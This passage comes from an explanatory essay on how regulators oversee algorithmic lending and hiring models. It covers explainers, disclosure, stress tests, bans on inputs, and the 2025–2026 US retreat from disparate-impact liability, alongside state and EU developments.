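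Blattner and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory of explainers. Their explainer is a linear regression that finds the weights on a few variables that best reproduce a complex model's scores. The regulator specifies the required weights, and the lender may use any model that produces them. Under their assumptions, a lender that wants accurate scores will change its model only as much as needed to produce those weights.

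Suppose borrowers differ only in whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, and all four combinations are equally common. As in the earlier example, the lender counts a credit line in a borrower's favour, while a regulator worried about a recession counts it against them. The regulator can either require a simple model that uses only past default, or allow a complex model and check it with an explainer that covers one variable. The table gives each borrower's score as a percentage chance of repaying:

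| Borrower | Lender's choice | Regulator's preference | Simple model | Explainer on past default | Explainer on credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 90 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| No default, credit line | 94 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 86 |
| Default, no credit line | 70 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 70 |
| Default, credit line | 74 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 66 |

A general-purpose explainer would cover past default, because it affects the lender's scores far more than the credit line does. The regulator would require average scores of 88 for borrowers without a past default and 68 for the others. The lender could comply by taking 4 points off everyone's score while still counting the credit line in borrowers' favour. Every score would then be 4 points away from the one the regulator wants.

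The simple model does better, since each of its scores is only 2 points from the score the regulator prefers. An explainer that covers the credit line does better still. With it, the regulator requires an average score of 80 for people without a credit line and 76 for people with one. The lender therefore takes 8 points off the scores of people who have a credit line, and all four scores match the regulator's preference.

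A regulator that can only use the wrong explainer should therefore sometimes require a simple model, depending on how much its objectives differ from the developer's. If the regulator merely wanted the credit line to add 3 points instead of 4, the explainer on past default would leave each score off by 0.5 points, and the simple model would leave it off by 1.5.

Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let f* be the lender's preferred score, f_P the regulator's, and R(·) the average squared error that remains after fitting the best linear formula to something with the permitted variables. When the two sides want different scores for the same population, the regulator should allow complex models with an explainer if

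R(f* − f_P) < R(f_P)

The left side measures how much of the disagreement the explainer misses, and the right side measures how much a simple model loses by leaving out useful information. In the example, R(f_P) = 2² = 4. R(f* − f_P) is 4² = 16 when the explainer is based on past default and zero when it is based on the credit line. Requiring a simple model is worthwhile only when the disagreement is large and hard to summarize, or when a simple model is nearly as accurate.

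The best explainer therefore covers the variables that best predict where the firm and regulator disagree. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict group membership, which may be quite different from those that best predict default. If the firm and regulator disagree about a recession, they are the variables that identify borrowers who would repay in normal times but not in a recession.

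### A test on 300,000 credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years. They trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex models added together many small decision trees. The simple models were linear formulas with five variables, and each explainer also covered five.

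In one test, the regulator disliked differences between the average scores of minority and other borrowers. The files did not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They assumed that the lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repaying of at least 85%. Error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and what happened, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0:

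| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's own complex model | 4.6 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, general explainer | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's own simple model | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explainer almost eliminated the approval gap, and its model was more accurate than either simple model. Most of the improvement came from having any explainer, since the general explainer closed about four-fifths of the gap. Under the targeted explainer, the two groups' average scores still differed by 4 percentage points, down from 10, which could matter if the lender also used scores to set interest rates.

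The targeted explainer raised the error by about 10%, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call small but a lender might not. The error was then as high as when the researchers predicted repayment from a commercial credit score alone, so a lender that had invested in a complex model to beat that score would lose its whole advantage on this measure. The lender's ranking of borrowers might suffer less, because shifting a group's scores adds to the error even if the order within the group stays the same.

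In the other test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in an economic downturn, while the lender gave the downturn a weight of 20%. The researchers added 50,000 people whose recent card applications lenders had rejected, and assumed that all of them would repay in normal times and default in a downturn. The last column combines the two errors using the lender's weights:

| Model | Error, normal times | Error, downturn | Error as the lender weighs it |
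|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own complex model | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.1101 |
| Complex model, general explainer | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.1298 |
| Complex model, targeted explainer | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.1308 |
| Lender's own simple model | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.1227 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.1417 |

The complex model worked well for the regulator only with an explainer. Without one, it did slightly worse in the downturn than the regulator's preferred simple model. The choice of explainer made little difference here, because signs of past credit trouble helped predict both default in general and default in a downturn.

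The effect on approvals was also modest. The lender's own model approved 64.8% of the people who defaulted in the downturn, and the model with the targeted explainer approved 63.5%.

Blattner and colleagues describe the gain from complex models as a Pareto improvement, one that leaves both sides better off. In the downturn test, this is true only when the comparison is with the regulator's preferred simple model. The lender would rather use its own simple model, which has a weighted error of 0.1227, than a complex model with the targeted explainer, which has a weighted error of 0.1308. If the law required simplicity but let lenders choose the weights, this lender would have no reason to support a switch to explainers. In the disparity test, however, the lender did better with the targeted explainer than with either simple model.

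The test also assumed that the regulator had a lot of expertise. To set the required weights, the researchers built the complex model the regulator would have chosen and then summarized it. A real agency would need similar data and staff, or would have to set the weights by judgement. The downturn was based on an assumption about rejected applicants, not on records of how people behaved in a recession. More generally, a simple summary can mislead because models that behave differently may produce the same summary.

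### Full disclosure

Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator that can see everything. Some employers in the model are prejudiced, and the regulator wants them to make the same decisions as the unprejudiced ones. The regulator cannot tell the two kinds of employer apart by looking at whom they favour. For example, one employer might prefer applicants who live nearby because they stay in the job longer, while another might prefer them because few Black people live nearby.

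If the regulator bans the use of distance, honest employers make worse predictions, but allowing it gives prejudiced employers an easy way to exclude people. When humans make the decisions, the regulator cannot fully avoid this trade-off, and some discrimination generally remains.

Regulators can check whether a hiring algorithm's inputs predict the outcome if employers disclose their training data, training procedure and decision rule. Suppose that, among otherwise similar past employees, 80% stayed for a year whether they lived nearby or further away. Distance then doesn't predict who stays, and the regulator can forbid that employer to use it. Rambachan and colleagues show that the best policy is to ban group membership as an input but allow every variable that predicts the outcome, which reduces discrimination in the model to zero.

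Disclosing only the decision rule changes nothing, because a rule that adds five points for living nearby looks the same whatever the employer's motive. Under a disclosure law, a published scoring formula may therefore seem transparent while leaving out the evidence needed to judge it.

Like the earlier result by Rambachan and colleagues, the promise of zero discrimination holds only if the employer and regulator agree on what to predict. There must also be enough data to establish which variables predict it, and the regulator's only goal must be to end prejudice.

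Firms often resist disclosure by arguing that it would reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that these concerns can be legitimate but argue that firms can also use them to hide self-serving behaviour. Cofone and Strandburg would base disclosure duties on the accuracy of an algorithm's measures and the pattern of its errors.

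Cofone and Strandburg think regulators can usually require firms to describe their training data and main design choices, even when secrecy is justified or nobody can fully interpret the model. But a description of the data reveals much less than the data themselves, and would not let a regulator test whether distance predicts how long people stay.

### Stress tests

A regulator can learn about a model without reading it by running it on test cases. Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess proposed this approach in 2019, borrowing from the stress tests supervisors use to check how banks would cope with a crisis. Gillis and colleagues explain that the regulator runs the finished model on data representing conditions the developer did not know about during training.

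Suppose two lenders both approve everyone who earns more than $40,000. At the first lender, 80% of male applicants and 78% of female applicants earn that much. At the second, 80% of men and 60% of women do. The lenders have approval gaps of 2 and 20 percentage points, although their models are identical. If the regulator ran both models on the same set of test applicants, it would find the same gap for each and could see that the difference between the lenders' gaps came from who had applied.

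An explainer describes how a few variables affect everyone's scores, while a stress test uses all the variables but only for a limited number of people. Gillis and colleagues think stress tests may be easier to carry out. They suit a regulator that knows which cases it is worried about, such as people with irregular incomes, but not which variables cause the problem.

The regulator has to keep the test cases secret and change them regularly. Otherwise a developer could tune its model to do well on them. The test cases also need to resemble real applicants. In the example of the two lenders, a test population in which men and women earned the same would produce no gap, so the test would miss the gap among the second lender's real applicants.

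### Banning or blurring inputs

Banning an input is easy to enforce, but a complex model can often reconstruct the missing information from other variables. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) examines when a ban is still a good idea. The regulator in the paper wants few errors in each of two groups and a small difference between the groups' error rates, while the firm wants only accuracy. Because the firm chooses the algorithm, the regulator can influence that choice only through the inputs.

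Besides allowing or banning an input, a regulator can blur it by grouping values together or adding random noise. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave applicants' test scores to the law school's admissions committee only in broad bands.

Suppose a college admits students from two groups, and half the applicants in each are qualified. A test identifies qualified applicants perfectly in group A but is right only 60% of the time in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B can afford to prepare for it. Without the test, the college can only guess which applicants are qualified.

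| What the college sees | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test scores | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| No test scores | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Scores blurred for group A only | 40% | 40% | 0 |

A regulator that cared only about equal error rates would rather ban test scores than let the college see them in full, even though the ban makes the college's decisions worse for both groups. But if the regulator knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can reverse 40% of group A's results at random before the college sees them. The gap in error rates is still zero, and both groups face fewer errors than under the ban. A regulator more concerned with accuracy would reverse fewer results, or none.

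Liang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If the regulator can use group membership when deciding what the firm sees, completely banning another input is worse for every regulator of the kind they study, as long as the input would improve some decisions in the group with more errors. If the two groups' minimum error rates are equal, as they are without the test in this example, the result requires that the input improve decisions in both groups.

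Banning group membership as an input leaves every regulator worse off when the other inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that the algorithm most accurate for each group makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. The college's test is not group-balanced, because the algorithm most accurate for group B still makes more errors in group B than in group A.

A regulator that controls an algorithm's inputs could reduce each applicant's details to a single recommendation to accept or reject. The firm would follow the recommendation as long as this worked better than deciding with no information. Under fairly weak conditions, the regulator can use this method to achieve whatever result it would have chosen by designing the algorithm itself.

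But if the regulator blurs scores for only one group, two applicants with the same test result can have different chances of admission because of their group, even though the college's algorithm never sees group membership. Liang and colleagues leave open how the law should classify this procedure. If the law bars regulators from using group membership at all, the best option for some of them can be to ban an input such as test scores completely.

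Input restrictions also require the regulator to know a good deal about the inputs before anyone trains a model. Gillis and colleagues conclude that restrictions are most useful when the regulator has this knowledge and its aims differ strongly from the firm's. They also suggest combining restrictions with explainers. For example, a regulator that can monitor only five variables could set the weights on those five and ban others it has reason to distrust.

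## Regulators with conflicting or changing objectives

Explainers, stress tests and bans on inputs help a regulator only if it has a clear objective. Economic models usually give the regulator one fixed objective, often the interest of society as a whole, but real regulators have narrower jobs, disagree with one another and change their objectives. Between April 2025 and August 2026, US federal agencies abandoned an objective that some of them had held since the 1970s.

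### Conflicting mandates

In the earlier lending example, the lender uses a threshold of 85.7%. An agency that counts the public benefit of repaid loans prefers a looser threshold of 75%, while one that counts the external cost of defaults prefers a stricter 90%. If the lender moves toward one agency's threshold, it moves further from the other's. A government that counted both effects would put the gain from a repaid loan at 20 and the loss from a default at 90, and would choose 81.8%, but neither agency is responsible for weighing both.

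US bank supervisors have to weigh access to credit against risk. *Did the Community Reinvestment Act Lead to Risky Lending?* (Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues, 2012) found that banks made about 5% more loans around the time of their community lending examinations, and that these loans defaulted about 15% more often. Other researchers dispute the result. Even if it is right, officials could disagree about whether wider access to credit justifies the additional defaults. If 4% of ordinary loans default, for example, a 15% increase would bring the rate to 4.6%.

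Equal outcomes can also conflict with equally accurate scores, as Caro and colleagues warned. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A lender with poor records on the second group aims for equal approval rates and accepts 70 people from each. All 70 in the first group repay, but only 45 in the second do. With better records, the lender can identify everyone who will repay, so it accepts 80 people from the first group and 60 from the second, and the approval rates are no longer equal.

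The approval gap has grown from zero to 20 percentage points, while the share of creditworthy people in the second group who get a loan has risen from 75% to 100%. These changes would solve an existing problem for an agency that tracks accuracy but create a new one for an agency that tracks approval rates.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The FDIC removed the doctrine from its examination manual that August and said it would look for discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact.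 Its only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports.

The CFPB published its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, but it now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test", the older name for the doctrine. The agency's main reason was that a regulation must match the statute's wording, even if people have long relied on a different reading. It adopted the rule largely as proposed in November 2025, despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

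The same rule narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban used to cover a lender's "acts or practices" and now covers only statements, including images. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by a consumer law group that opposes the rule, predicts that lenders will use targeted online advertising to offer their best products to some groups and not others.

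The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit statute, followed on 7 August 2026, announcing that it would bring no more disparate-impact cases of any kind but would still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. It also reversed a position it had taken in 2022, when it began to accuse car dealers of "unfair discrimination" under its general consumer protection law. Its commissioners had split along party lines over whether that law allowed such claims. President Trump later dismissed the commission's Democratic members, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The ruling lets presidents change the agency's objective more quickly.

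Federal agencies also turned against special purpose credit programs. Under the CFPB's new rule, a for-profit lender can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. If it uses another protected characteristic, such as age, it must show that each participant would have been refused credit because of that characteristic. The old rules still apply to programs run by non-profits.

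In June 2026, the CFPB withdrew advice on designing special purpose credit programs that it had issued in December 2020, during Trump's first term. On 25 August, the CFPB and six other agencies withdrew the 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to create these programs. The agencies said they wanted to make clear that lenders may not discriminate on prohibited grounds, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Jointly Rescind 2022 Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026).

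### Agency rules and the meaning of a statute

An agency can change its regulations and choose which cases to bring, but it cannot repeal an act of Congress. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The FTC cites that decision to dismiss the Federal Reserve's and the CFPB's earlier support for disparate impact, but the decision weakens the CFPB's new reading just as much.

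The legal position therefore depends on what the applicant wanted:

| Decision | Congress and the courts | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 | The EEOC has stopped investigating such claims |
| Mortgages | The Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation |
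| Car loans, credit cards and personal loans | Some district courts have accepted it, but no appeals court has | The CFPB and FTC say the statute does not allow it |

The law is least settled for the last row. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a statute allows disparate-impact claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and if allowing such claims fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act met this test because it bars conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded from this wording, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), that the Act covers only intentional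 discrimination.

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked courts to strike down the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two consultancies sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. The National Urban League, one of the country's oldest civil rights groups, and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The first case was still open then.

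The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies heavily on legislative history. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the credit statute cited *Griggs*, and Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the statute to intentional discrimination but passed neither. The complaint also challenges the rulemaking procedure, including a comment period of only 32 days and a cost-benefit analysis that the plaintiffs consider empty. A court could therefore overturn the rule without deciding what the statute means.

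The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that Congress wrote the credit statute's key words in 1974, so a 1976 report reveals little about their meaning. It adds that no court seems to have tested the statute against the standard set in *Inclusive Communities*.

The government has the better argument from the text. The plaintiffs point out that *Griggs* used the phrase "on the basis of", but the Court was describing unfair barriers in its own words, not quoting Title VII. The plaintiffs have the better argument from history, because regulators from both political parties spent almost fifty years reading the statute the way they do. Recent Supreme Court decisions have tended to favour text, so the plaintiffs' procedural complaints matter more to their case.

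### Whether disparate impact makes firms weigh race

Supporters of the change think the doctrine causes the discrimination that civil rights law forbids. They argue that almost every standard affects some groups more than others, so a firm can be sure of avoiding a claim only by making its results proportionate across groups. The FTC cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who had not had to pay out on her promise of $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group.

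*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is an example of conflicting regulatory objectives. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, the city threw out the results, denying promotions to people who had earned them. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the government cannot pressure employers into decisions that the Constitution would forbid the government itself to make. The FTC adds that disparities often begin outside the firm, for example in schooling, and that courts are experienced at spotting neutral excuses for deliberate discrimination. It also objects to agencies guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses, a method with high error rates for minorities.

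Opponents reply that intent is the wrong test when nobody designed a practice to exclude anyone. Rules such as the bank's $60,000 minimum loan can shut out far more people than an openly prejudiced manager, and the bank will have no emails that show intent to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the problem grows with automation, because a model's predictions can reproduce past discrimination without anyone choosing to discriminate. For example, a law against intentional discrimination would probably not have covered the health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

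Evidence from lending gives only limited support to the claim that the doctrine forces firms to balance their results by race. Upstart and many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews resisted giving up accuracy to reduce disparity, though they did compare models by their effect on each race. The main dispute is whether choosing between two race-neutral models because of that effect counts as discrimination. Opponents of the federal change think such a choice removes a needless barrier, while the Office of Legal Counsel considers any neutral action discriminatory if its purpose is to alter racial balance.

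The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact as a way to expose hidden intent, but with three limits. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to prove that this particular practice caused the disparity, and identify an alternative that is equally effective. The last limit would let an employer refuse any fairer model that was slightly less accurate, which was Upstart's position on credit. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts hearing private cases such as Mobley's.

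### States that want more than federal agencies

Nearly every state has its own credit discrimination law, and some cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders of this in a letter, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Massachusetts had already used state law against Earnest. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) therefore advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether.

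New Jersey went furthest with a rule it adopted in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to block it. The association says the rule lets a claimant use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In home lending, it says, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas federal law requires the claimant to prove that one did. The association argues that lenders can comply safely only by considering race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This account of the rule comes from its opponents, and no judge had ruled when they filed the case.

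A national lender may thus face a state that expects it to reduce a disparity and a federal agency that may treat the attempt as discrimination. It could pay to build a separate model for each state, or use one model everywhere and risk action by whichever regulator objects.

States also change their aims. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact, in areas such as lending and hiring. A federal executive order of December 2025 criticised the law by name on the ground that it might force AI models to produce false results. Colorado's legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to apply from 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care and relies mainly on telling people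 when an automated system is involved, explaining unfavourable decisions, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review.

### Later dates for the EU AI Act

The EU has kept its objective but postponed the rules meant to achieve it. The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, targets job adverts, filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The duties for such systems, which include keeping records and allowing human oversight, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that firms would use to comply were not ready.

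In the meantime, Europe's older discrimination laws apply, including the rules on indirect discrimination that the Dutch institute used against Meta. The AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as race, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias, whereas many US lenders hide applicants' race from the people who build their models.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator's objective can also drift towards that of the firms it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treats regulation as something that industries seek and politicians supply. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

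Suppose a fair-lending rule would cost each of 100 lenders $1 million and benefit each of 10 million borrowers by $20. The rule would cost lenders $100 million in total and be worth $200 million to borrowers. But each lender would gain by spending several hundred thousand dollars to defeat it, while hardly any borrower would spend an afternoon defending it. Regulators may also depend on firms for information, as bank supervisors do when they review banks' own risk models, or they may hope to work for those firms later.

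*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers unusually good evidence on how much it matters which regulator examines a bank, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many US banks under the same rules, on a schedule the banks do not choose. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks were more likely to fail in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

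The researchers found no support for the idea that state officials went easy on banks in the hope of jobs, although the leniency looks like regulatory capture. The difference between state and federal supervisors was related to how much weight they gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. A state official who spares a weak bank because the town needs its loans has a different objective from a federal official, but has not necessarily been captured by the bank.

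A change in political aims explains most of the federal retreat from disparate impact better than regulatory capture does. The retreat began with a presidential order that covered the whole government, and it also restricted credit programs that some banks wanted to run. It does suit many lenders, as the mortgage bankers' lawsuit suggests. The EU's delay is harder to judge, because companies had lobbied for more time and the standards really were late.

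Some supporters of strict rules also have a financial interest in them. Two of the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the CFPB, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis or software, and they say they have lost work as lenders adjust to the rule. One of the law firms representing them is Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart. This financial interest does not make the plaintiffs' arguments wrong. The lost work they report is also early evidence that lenders are testing less, although plaintiffs have to show harm to sue and the complaint gives no figures for the lost work.

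Lenders may keep testing if they expect other authorities to act. Suppose a search for a fairer model costs 20,000, and a successful state or private claim would cost the lender 60,000. The search is worthwhile if it eliminates a more than one-in-three chance of such a claim succeeding. A lender that makes only car loans in a state with weak laws would probably stop testing, but one that makes mortgages in New Jersey might continue.

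### Firms that are fairer than the rule requires

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, runs programs to increase homeownership among households of colour, including a special purpose credit program. The federal housing department is investigating these programs. On 18 November 2026, California and other states wrote to the bank to oppose the investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The bank's policy is closer to these states' objectives than to the federal department's.

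Misalignment is a gap between the firm's objective and the regulator's, so a change in the regulator's objective can widen or narrow it even if the firm does nothing. In the earlier example based on Blattner and colleagues' formula, a regulator whose dislike of disparity (λ) was 0.032 wanted a score of 87% for an applicant with an 84% chance of repaying. If a new administration set λ to zero, the regulator would want a score of 84%. A lender that had always used the most accurate score would then become aligned with the regulator without changing who gets loans.

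Suppose the lender has a λ of 0.024, perhaps because it wants new customers or expects the old rule to return. It would want to score this applicant at 86.25%, which is 2.25 percentage points too high for the federal agency and 0.75 points too low for a state that still has a λ of 0.032. Calling the lender "misaligned" is therefore uninformative unless we also say which regulator it is misaligned with.

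The federal position also does not fit the formula well, because the formula assumes that regulators judge a model by its results. A regulator with a λ of zero would be indifferent between the two equally profitable models described earlier, with approval gaps of 6 and 2 percentage points. But on the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, a lender could use the second model if its staff built that one first, and might break the law by choosing it to help a racial group. The model would be identical in both cases, so the regulator could not distinguish them with a stress test and would need evidence of the lender's motive, such as emails and meeting minutes.
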